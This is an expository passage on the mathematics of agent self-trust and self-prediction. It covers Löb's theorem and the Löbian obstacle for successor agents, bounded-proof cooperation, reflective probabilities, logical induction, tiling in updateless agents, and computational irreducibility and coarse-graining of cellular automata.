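2. If L has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove □L.
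3. Together these give a proof of P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
4. It can already prove □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
5. That is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
6. It can therefore prove □L, and with step 4 it proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that 0 = 1 has no proof, or in other words that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

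### Handing over to a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that designs its own replacement. Suppose an agent runs a dam and opens a gate only if it can prove that this won't flood the valley. It designs a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. Switching on the successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that doing so won't flood the valley.

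The agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor will open a gate only after finding a proof that doing so is safe. It then needs to infer "this is safe" from "there is a proof that this is safe". If it could prove that this inference holds for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every action safe, including the ones that flood the valley. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

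The obstacle disappears if the agent can see the successor's finished proofs, since it can check them line by line. But a successor is useful mainly because it will find proofs that its predecessor hasn't found. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) summarises the Vingean Principle as the requirement that a theory of trust allow for a truster who can't predict what the trusted agent will do. A reflective oracle doesn't help meet this requirement, because it makes the successor's choices predictable.

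The agent can also give the successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀₀. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that T₉₉ is sound and hand over to a successor that uses T₉₉. After 100 replacements, the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor that uses even T₀. Each agent in the chain can also prove less than the one before.

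### Trusting proofs up to a given length

The dam's agent might settle for trusting only proofs of up to a million symbols. For any one sentence P and any length *n*, it can prove "if P has a proof of at most *n* symbols, then P". Either P has such a proof, which the agent can copy, or it has none, which the agent can show by checking every string of up to *n* symbols. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the agent can derive P this way only when P has a short proof.

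A theory can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most *n* symbols by checking every string of that length or shorter, but the length of this proof grows exponentially with *n*. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that a large class of theories, including Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), can prove the same statement with a proof whose length is at most polynomial in *n*. For theories with finitely many axioms, a proof of length proportional to *n* is enough. His survey *The Lengths of Proofs* covers concrete bounds of this kind.

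The short proofs rely on a theory's ability to define truth for its own sentences up to a fixed complexity, which Tarski's theorem doesn't rule out. Every sentence in a proof of *n* symbols has limited complexity, so the theory can show that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each step preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is false, no such proof can end with it.

The proofs can't be much shorter than this. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that they need at least *n*^ε symbols for some ε above 0, and Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites a stronger bound that Pudlák published in 1987, which grows like

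*n*/(log *n*)².

Doubling the length that the agent wants to certify therefore roughly doubles the work. If we ignore constant factors, an agent that can write a million symbols can't certify a successor's proofs of a trillion symbols. It could do so easily with an extra axiom that the successor's theory is consistent, because it would then only have to write down the number *n*, which takes about log *n* symbols. But the agent's theory would then have to be stronger than its successor's, so each successor in the chain would again be weaker than the last.

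Each of these proofs covers a single length. The agent might hope to cover all lengths with one proof, by treating the length as a variable. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that a version of Löb's theorem applies there too. Let φ[*k*] be a statement about a number *k*, and let □ₖ mean "there is a proof of at most *k* symbols that". In the form given by *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), the theorem is that if a system proves

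for all *k* > *k*₁, □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*],

then there is a threshold *k*₂ such that φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols for every *k* above *k*₂.

The reason is again that the limit of *k* symbols grows faster than the argument. The argument follows Löb's steps, and its length depends on *k* mainly through the places where *k* is written out. In binary, the number one million takes only 20 digits. As *k* grows, the argument soon fits within the limit.

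If φ[*k*] is simply 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system can't use a single proof to show that all its short proofs are trustworthy. Bounding proof length therefore weakens the Löbian obstacle but doesn't remove it. An agent that fixes the length in advance can prove that its proofs up to that length are trustworthy, with work that grows almost in proportion to the length. The obstacle remains for an agent that wants one proof to cover every length.

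### When a proof makes itself true

The same theorem lets programs cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DupocBot(*k*) is a program that reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

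For all large enough *k*, DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let φ[*k*] be the statement that they both cooperate. If φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols, both programs will find it and cooperate, so φ[*k*] is true. This conditional can be proved from the programs' code. Critch's theorem then implies that, for large enough *k*, φ[*k*] itself has a proof short enough for both programs to find.

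Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the programs' rule, but the proof search determines which outcome occurs. Earlier programs of this type cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so even a trivial difference in the code made them defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have now checked this kind of cooperation by machine. It also describes a rival method in which each program usually simulates its opponent but has a small probability of acting without simulating, which stops the simulations from nesting forever.

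This doesn't help the agent at the dam, because proving that a gate is safe has no effect on whether the gate is safe. DupocBot can safely trust a proof that it will cooperate because finding the proof makes it cooperate.

### Probabilities strictly between two fractions

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can know its own probabilities almost exactly. Their agent assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, and its language includes a symbol for P itself, so it can have beliefs about its own beliefs. Its probabilities obey the usual rules and also a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*,

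if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P("φ") < *b*) = 1.

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within any narrower range around 0.7. But the principle does not make it certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This imprecision keeps the liar sentence from causing a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below ½". P(G) must be ½, because any lower value would make the agent certain of G, and any higher value would make it certain that G is false. For the same reason, a reflective oracle has to answer yes half the time when asked about a program that does the opposite of its answer.

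If the principle also covered closed intervals, the agent could set both *a* and *b* to ½ and become certain that P(G) is exactly ½. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 rather than ½. With open intervals, the agent is certain only that P(G) is extremely close to ½. It assigns probability ½ to P(G) being below ½ by less than any fraction it can name, so there is no contradiction.

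MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the existence proof for reflective oracles. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them.

The reflection principle lets the agent know its own probabilities, but that knowledge alone doesn't give it a reason to trust them. If the agent trusted them, then learning that its probability for a sentence is below ½ should presumably lead it to give that sentence a probability below ½. This fails for G, because learning that P(G) is below ½ would make the agent certain of G.

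The agent can also be certain of something false. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of H, so P(H) would be 1. P(H) must therefore be 1, which makes H false. The agent is still certain of H because it believes that P(H) is below 1 by an infinitesimal amount.

For this reason the agent can't be certain of its own reflection principle. If it were, and were also certain that its probabilities obeyed the usual rules, it could use the argument about H to conclude that P(H) is 1. It is already certain that P(H) is below 1, so its beliefs would be contradictory. Probability therefore removes Tarski's limit for an agent that only needs to know its own probabilities to any chosen precision. The limit on self-endorsement survives, because the agent follows the reflection principle but can't be certain that it does.

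### Coin tosses cannot complete arithmetic

No program can compute such probabilities exactly. Suppose one could compute probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic, giving every axiom of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and obeying all the rules of probability. We could then list the sentences and settle each in turn with a random draw. If the first sentence had probability 0.6, we would accept it with probability 0.6 and otherwise accept its negation. We would do the same for the second sentence, using its probability given the first result, and so on. With probability 1, the accepted sentences would form a completion of Peano arithmetic, which is a consistent theory that includes the Peano axioms and decides every sentence.

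Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no ordinary algorithm produces such a theory. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a randomised algorithm produces one with probability zero. Random guessing can still succeed on finitely many sentences. At least one way of deciding 20 sentences is consistent, so guessing finds a consistent one with a probability of at least 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The probability of deciding every sentence consistently falls to zero as the list grows.

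Levin's *Forbidden Information* cites two results that together give a short proof. The first, by Frank Stephan, concerns random sequences, which are sequences of coin tosses that pass every computable statistical test, as almost all sequences do. Stephan showed that any random sequence that is enough to compute a completion of Peano arithmetic is also enough to compute which programs halt. So an algorithm that turned coin tosses into completions with positive probability would yield one that solved the halting problem with positive probability.

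The second result, from 1956, shows that coin tosses can't solve the halting problem. If a randomised algorithm produces a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, an ordinary program can compute that sequence. There must be some initial run of tosses after which the algorithm has a more than even chance of producing the sequence. A program with those tosses built in can go through the possible continuations and take a majority vote on each term. If coin tosses could solve the halting problem, an ordinary program could therefore solve it too, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

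Levin also proved the stronger result that a specific infinite sequence shares an infinite amount of information with every completion of Peano arithmetic, so having any completion would reveal an unlimited amount about that sequence. According to *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), one such sequence is the digits of Ω, the probability that a universal computer halts when it runs a random program. Levin argues that no physical process can increase the information one has about a specific sequence, and concludes that no process of any kind will produce a completion. His claim about physical processes is a reasonable postulate, not a theorem.

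Gödel's limit on complete theories therefore survives randomisation. It also means that a computable agent can't have perfectly coherent probabilities about arithmetic at any finite time, so its probabilities can become coherent only as time goes to infinity.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat for ever

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if a particular sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents is a probability of 30 per cent. Each day, a slow process publishes a few more theorems, the algorithm sets its prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

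A trader is a program that computes its trading strategy in polynomial time. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit. For example, suppose a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true. If late digits of π are too hard to compute in time, the share's price must approach 10 cents. If it stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share for every digit, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average of 10 cents per share.

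The algorithm sets its prices by giving each trader a limited budget, combining the traders into a single firm and looking for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, as the bets do in defensive forecasting.

Logical inductors learn their own prices. If today's price for a sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8, but not too close to either end, then the price of "today's price for that sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8" approaches $1 over time. This holds for any sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can generate efficiently.

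Logical inductors can also handle the liar paradox. Suppose that each day's sentence is "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price were 25 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on all of them, and a trader could keep buying shares for at most 25 cents that later paid $1. If it were 35 cents or more on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on all of them, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for at least 35 cents. A logical inductor allows neither, and the same argument works for any smaller margin, so the price tends to 30 cents. For any other threshold *p* between 0 and 1, the price tends to *p*.

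A trader might try to profit from the tiny remaining deviations by buying at 29.999 cents and selling at 30.001. But its orders have to change gradually with the price, so they can't jump from buying to selling at 30 cents. The price ends up so close to 30 cents that the trader's orders on either side are almost the same.

By the self-trust theorem, the inductor defers to its future prices before it has worked out what they will be or why. For example, if it conditions on its price for a sentence being above 80 cents a year from now, its current probability for that sentence is at least about 80 per cent. The approximation improves over time.

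The condition "above 80 cents" has to be gradual too, with its weight rising from zero at 80 cents to full weight slightly above that. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would fail for the sentence "a year from now, my price for this sentence will be at most 80 cents", because learning that the price will be above 80 cents would show that the sentence is false.

A logical inductor can come to trust that its axioms are consistent, but only for proofs of bounded length. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day *n* for the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols" tends to $1. The inductor therefore becomes confident about proofs far too long for it to check. But if its theorems come from Peano arithmetic, its price for full consistency converges to a number strictly between $0 and $1. This is because a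 logical inductor becomes certain only of what its theorems prove, and by Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

An agent that needs confidence in the limit rather than proof therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle, though it still can't be fully certain about its own axioms. It is much less clear what the agent can rely on by a given date. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor and their algorithm as impractical. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, so its trust in its later beliefs isn't enough by itself to determine whether it should let its later self act.

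### An agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other, given the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai. For each observation, the agent asks which response it would have preferred before it observed anything. Such an agent may still want to rewrite itself if its decisions are badly coordinated. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice and can't remember its first choice when making the second. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80 per cent confident that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It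 therefore chooses red, although it would do better to rewrite itself to choose green both times.

The main theorem assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that a modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Suppose the agent considers forcing a particular response on its later self. The result can't be better than that of the best combination of a present action and a later response. If the agent expects its later self to choose the response in that combination, it gains nothing by forcing one.

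The theorem respects the Vingean Principle because the agent knows how its later self will decide but not what it will decide. However, it relies on a demanding assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent's estimate of the value of its later choice to be at least as high as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they regard the assumption as close to violating the Vingean Principle.

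Logical induction doesn't yet fit updateless decision theory, though it looks like a natural way to weaken the assumption. An updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues sketch extra conditions that they think might solve this, but haven't proved it.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge its later choice by some amount ε. The argument still works, except that the agent may now value a modification over no modification by up to ε. The follow-up also claims that the average error tends to zero if the agent learns from experience. One version of this result requires the agent's choices in different situations to be independent in a certain sense, and another requires the agent to keep exploring. There is no sign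 that anyone has reviewed the proofs.

Even if they are correct, an average error that shrinks towards zero is a weak guarantee here. Suppose the agent makes a serious error on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By day 10,000 it has made 100 such errors, which is 1 per cent of days, and this share keeps falling towards zero. But a single error may lead the agent to rewrite itself, and it may not be able to undo the change.

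Other recent work also replaces proof with approximate trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an agent trust its successor approximately and for a limited period, not that it verify itself exactly. It takes as given that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program modification whether it is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify a modification before adopting it, and uses fixed points to construct cases where the verifier fails.

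A limited trial can't settle every case either. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent modification is, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

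## Can an agent forecast itself without running itself in full?

An agent can always find out what it will decide by finishing its deliberation, but it can't find out earlier by running a complete copy of that deliberation within it. The copy would take at least as many steps as the original, but the original would consist of the copy plus at least one more step. Any forecast the agent makes before it decides must therefore leave out some steps of the deliberation.

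Some processes can be forecast without being run in full. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day until then. Whether an agent can forecast itself this way depends on what the forecast has to include.

### Processes without a shortcut

Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate each step or watch them. A shortcut, he reasoned, requires a calculation more sophisticated than the process itself. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, and he expected that no physical device can do more than a universal computer can. If he is right, no device has a general shortcut for predicting such a system.

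Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, of which the Game of Life is one. The simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, have a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the next colour for each of the eight possible colourings of these three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

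Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Simulating 1,024 steps from a single black cell takes about a million cell updates, but there is a shortcut. When the number of steps n is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the only black cells are the ones n places to the left and right of the start. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell copies its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Yet rule 30's pattern looks random, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it.

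Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to make precise Wolfram's idea that, for some processes, nothing computes the result faster than the process itself does. The definition has to concern one program that works for every step of the process, because for any single step a program could print a stored answer. Speed also depends on the machine. Checking whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards takes about *n*² steps on a Turing machine with one tape, but only about *n* with two. Redesigning most Turing machines to do more in each step can also speed them up by any constant factor.

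Under their definition, a process is computationally irreducible if every program that can compute its *n*th state, for all *n*, follows approximately the same path as the fastest program that lists the states in order up to the *n*th. A program follows approximately the same path if, on its way to state *n*, it writes a note for each earlier state, in order, from which a fixed decoder can recover that state in much less time than the listing program spends on an average state.

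So no program can be faster than the listing program by more than a constant factor. If one were, we could add the decoder to it with little extra running time, and the result would list all the states faster than the fastest program that does so.

Zwirn and Delahaye suggested processes that might meet their definition, including rules 30 and 110, but didn't prove that any particular process does. Another of their candidates, 2^*n* written in decimal, looks like a mistake. Repeated squaring gets from 2 to 2^1024 in ten multiplications and skips almost all the powers in between. With a fast method of multiplication, this takes much less time than listing every power. *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses a similar definition, still describes the irreducibility of rule 110 as something to be proved. Whether a process is irreducible may also depend on how one writes the problem down, according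 to a finding cited in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

### Chaotic, undecidable or just slow

Chaos is a different obstacle to prediction, because small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Take the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An error of one in a billion grows to cover the entire range in about 30 steps. But there is a shortcut if the starting number is known exactly. Starting from 1/7, the values cycle through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so the value after a million steps is 2/7. With Rule 30, a computer can store the starting row exactly, so there is no measurement error, but a forecaster still seems to need to compute every step.

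A question is undecidable, by contrast, if no program answers it correctly in all cases, however long the program runs. The colour of a given cell after a million steps is decidable, because one can run the automaton that far and look. Whether a pattern will ever die out may be undecidable, because a pattern that is still alive after a long simulation could die out later. Wolfram connects the two ideas by arguing that, without a shortcut, a question about the infinite future may need an infinitely long simulation.

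An agent with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input eventually starts repeating itself, so every question about its future is decidable. In practice, the obstacle to self-prediction is time, because an agent with 1,000 bits of memory could run for up to 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits, before repeating a state.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The best evidence that some computations can't be shortened is the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) and shows that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. Zwirn and Delahaye use a version in which *f*(*n*) is a number of steps larger than the input length *n*, and *g*(*n*) is any function that grows faster than log *n*. Some yes-or-no problem can then be solved in about *f*(*n*)*g*(*n*) steps but not in about *f*(*n*). For instance, some problem can be solved in about *n*² log² *n*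 steps, but no program solves it in about *n*².

The proof is the diagonal argument with a time limit, and the factor *g*(*n*) accounts for the overhead of simulating one machine on another. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that a universal machine can't be sped up by more than a factor of about log² *n*. A forecaster that has to handle every program therefore can't be much faster than simulation on all of them.

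Lloyd applies the earlier version of the theorem to decisions. Besides the agents with a deadline of *T* steps described earlier, he considers universal deciders, which can read a description of any decider, including themselves, and work out what it would decide. A universal decider answering questions about its own decisions must sometimes take more than *T* steps. Lloyd argues that this is why people feel free, since they generally can't know what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding, even if that process is fully deterministic.

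He also claims that predicting our decisions takes at least as much computation, on average, as making them. The theorem doesn't support this, because it doesn't establish what share of deciders a given method fails to predict, or that any particular agent is among them. A program that counts to a billion and then answers yes is easy to forecast without counting. If an agent faces only 20 possible questions, a table of 20 answers is enough to forecast it, although someone has to fill in the table first.

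Lloyd supplies a counterexample himself. For years he and his wife went to lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order, and she didn't have to simulate him reading the menu to know it.

### When a summary follows its own rule

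A forecast can sometimes leave out most of a system's details. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that Kepler's laws give a good approximation to the orbit of a gas planet without describing any of its gas molecules. This works because the planet's future position depends on its present position and velocity, and hardly at all on how the gas is moving inside it. Rate-distortion theory measures the length of a summary, but a short summary is useless for forecasting if its next value depends on the details it leaves out.

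A small example shows when a summary can be run by itself. Suppose a writer notes every ten minutes whether she is writing, reading email or reading the news. If she is writing, then at the next check she will still be writing with probability 0.5, and will be reading email or the news with probability 0.25 each. From either email or news, she returns to writing with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues what she was doing. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one.

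She can merge email and news into one state, "distracted". She moves from writing to distracted with probability 0.5, and back with probability 0.4 from either distraction. The two-state chain gives exactly the same forecasts of whether she will be writing as the full chain does. In both chains, she writes 4/9 of the time in the long run.

Now suppose the news is more absorbing, so that she returns from it with probability only 0.1. When she has just become distracted, email and news are equally likely, so her chance of returning at the next check is 0.25. If she has been distracted at six checks in a row, she is probably reading the news, and the chance is only about 0.135. To forecast correctly, she now needs to know more than whether she is distracted. She must also keep track of how long she has been distracted or what she is reading.

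One can merge states exactly if all the states in each group have the same total probability of moving to any other given group. Mathematicians call such a chain lumpable. If the condition fails, a merged chain may still be a useful approximation. With a return probability of 0.16, the writer's two-state chain gives the correct long-run share of writing, about 24 per cent. But it underestimates her chance of returning when she has just become distracted and overestimates it when she has been distracted for a while.

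### Coarse versions of 256 automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether automata that seem irreducible have summaries of this kind. They searched for coarse-grainings of the 256 elementary rules in three steps.

1. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and ran the automaton *N* steps at a time. A block's next pattern then depends only on that block and its two neighbours.
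2. They gave each of the 2^*N* possible block patterns a label, with fewer labels than patterns.
3. They checked whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next label. If so, the labels follow a rule of their own, and one can run that rule instead of the original.

The check is the same as the one for merging the writer's states, except that nothing is random. It also has to hold exactly for every starting row. With two labels, there are 14 ways to label blocks of two cells without giving every pattern the same label, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of these labelings. For larger blocks, they used another search, which starts by merging two patterns and merges more only when the check requires it.

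They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They didn't know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

Some of the coarse versions are informative. Rule 184 is a simple traffic model in which black cells are cars. A car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, labels each pair of cells by whether it contains no cars, one car or two. The labels follow their own rule, which tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams without recording where each car is.

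Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. A small change to the starting row can alter the detailed pattern without limit, but it doesn't affect the blocks unless it changes the color of one of them. A forecaster who only wants to know when the large black regions will disappear can therefore use rule 128.

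Rule 110 was the most important test, because Matthew Cook had proved that it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld call it irreducible for this reason. Their definition is looser than Zwirn and Delahaye's and treats irreducible and undecidable as the same. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two of the 64 patterns. With blocks of 12, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096, or about 28 per cent. The details they removed do not affect what happens later, so the coarse automaton is still as complex as the original.

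They also found a coarse version of rule 110 that is easy to predict, but it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. If one label stands for this pattern and another for every other block of five cells, the first label disappears after one coarse step. The coarse automaton is therefore rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. Rules 18, 54 and 126 also have rule 0 as a coarse version.

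The count of 240 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested thousands of random automata and found that, as the blocks get larger, the share with at least one pattern that can't recur approaches 100 per cent. Nearly every automaton then has a coarse version that only describes the absence of such a pattern. They also give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its design leaves part of the rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by having cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases, and found a four-colour coarse version that tracks some stationary structures. But the predictable part again leaves out the interesting computation.

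Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to label the possible seven-cell blocks with two labels, far too many to try one by one. Their algorithm assigns one label at a time, works out which other labels must follow, and backtracks as soon as it finds a contradiction. It covered all pairs of elementary rules on an ordinary laptop.

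It found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven. Their coarse behaviour is always simple, in that the pattern becomes uniform at once, stays as it is, reverses its colours at every step, slides sideways, or has regions of one colour that steadily shrink. Twenty rules, including the 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain, had no coarse version among the elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. Song and Grochow point out that there is still no method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any block size.

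### Averages that no program can compute

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for any coarse variable they could predict. But a forecaster often needs to predict a particular variable. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) prove in *More Really is Different* that some natural coarse variables are undecidable, including the average magnetization of a material.

The material is an infinite flat grid of magnetic spins, each either 0 or 1. Each spin interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The interactions repeat from block to block, so a finite description specifies them all. The spins settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy.

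Gu and colleagues design small blocks whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation, with the inputs along one edge and the outputs along the opposite edge. When the blocks are tiled into a grid, each layer represents one time step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along one edge of the grid sets the automaton's starting row. If the automaton can run any program, the grid's lowest-energy arrangement contains the whole history of the program encoded in that row.

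The spins that carry the computation could be too small a share of the total to affect the average magnetization much, so Gu and colleagues add "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 0 or all 1 depending on the cell they copy. These blocks can be large enough to dominate the average. The magnetization then depends on how many of the automaton's cells are alive over its entire history, which depends on what the program does. No general method can find the magnetization of every such grid, because it would also settle undecidable questions about programs. The same technique works for correlations between spins. Other researchers have proved undecidability results for the spectral gap, the energy difference between a quantum system's lowest state and the next one up, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) continues that work.

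The proof requires an infinite grid in its lowest-energy state. Gu and colleagues expect it to extend to materials at ordinary temperatures but don't prove this. They also note that many grids of this type have been solved in practice. Like Lloyd's theorem, the result rules out a method that works for every case. It also shows that averaging over many parts doesn't guarantee simplicity, because a system can be built so that its average depends on one long calculation.

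### How noise can help

Even a system described by a single number can have long-run averages that no program can compute. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) presents a simple system whose typical statistical behaviour is non-computable, and *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs examples among the quadratic maps, which repeatedly replace *x* by *ax*(1 − *x*). These systems have no noise, but Braverman, Grigo and Rojas showed in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) that a small amount of random noise can make a system's long-run statistics computable, even if they are non-computable without it.

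For example, suppose a machine runs a program and shows a green light until the program halts, after which the light turns red and stays red. In the long run, the light is red all of the time if the program halts and none of the time if it doesn't, so a method that could tell which for any given program would solve the halting problem.

Now suppose that each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disturbance that wipes the machine's memory and restarts the program. If the program needs *h* steps to halt, the light is red for a share 0.999^*h* of the time in the long run. For *h* = 500, this is about 61 per cent. A forecaster can simulate the program for 20,000 steps. If it halts within that time, she knows *h* and can compute the share. If it doesn't, the share is at most about two in a billion, because the machine almost never runs for 20,000 steps without a disturbance. Either way, she can forecast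 the share accurately without having to find out whether the program would eventually halt.

Noise can gradually erase the effects of a system's distant past, along with the long computations that made its statistics hard to find. It also changes those statistics. Without noise, the light in the example would be red 100 per cent of the time rather than 61 per cent.

The weaker the noise, the further ahead the forecaster has to simulate. For the same accuracy, she needs 20 million steps if the chance of a disturbance is one in a million, and 2 × 10¹⁶ steps if the machine corrects its errors so well that the chance is 1 in 10¹⁵. An agent that protects its memory well therefore gets less help from noise. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) studies the trade-off between noise and the memory the forecaster needs.

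Noise also makes the near future harder to predict. The forecaster may know that the light is red 61 per cent of the time but not know what colour it will be at a particular moment next week.

### Is a decision a coarse quantity?

A yes-or-no decision is as coarse as a quantity can be, since it takes only one bit to record. But a coarse quantity can still be hard to forecast, as is the magnetization of Gu and colleagues' grid, which is a single number. Forecasting a decision takes little computation only if the decision depends on some small part of the agent's state that can be tracked without tracking the rest.

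Habits come close to meeting this condition. Knowing which restaurant Lloyd was in was enough to forecast his lunch. But if a chess player will sacrifice her queen only when she can find a forced checkmate, her decision depends on the result of a long calculation, and moving a single pawn can reverse her choice. She might know that she sacrifices her queen in one game out of 200, but even if that forecast is well calibrated, it helps her little with the position in front of her. Like one of the magnifier blocks, her decision turns the result of a calculation into something visible from across the room.

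Krumm and Müller suspect that the chess player is closer to the normal case. They imagine a computer that works out what a cook will make for breakfast. The cook knows how to make thousands of different breakfasts, and he makes an omelette with maple syrup on mornings when he remembers his late Canadian wife. They conjecture that such a computer typically has to reproduce something corresponding to his thoughts and emotions, even if it has unlimited time. In their semi-formal version, a universal machine reproduces the results of most programs by some kind of step-by-step simulation. The standard textbook universal machines work this way, but Krumm and Müller haven't been able to settle whether all universal machines must. Even if they must, the conjecture concerns machines that can reproduce the results of every program, whereas Lloyd's wife had to predict only one man's lunch.

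There is also reason to expect that an agent's hardest decisions will be difficult for it to forecast. If it knew a quick and reliable way to find out what it would decide, it could decide that way. Deliberating would then take no longer than forecasting, so the agent wouldn't know the result in advance. An agent that always uses the quickest method it knows therefore can't reliably forecast its decisions before it makes them, although one that deliberates for longer than it needs to, as Lloyd did over the menu, can do so.

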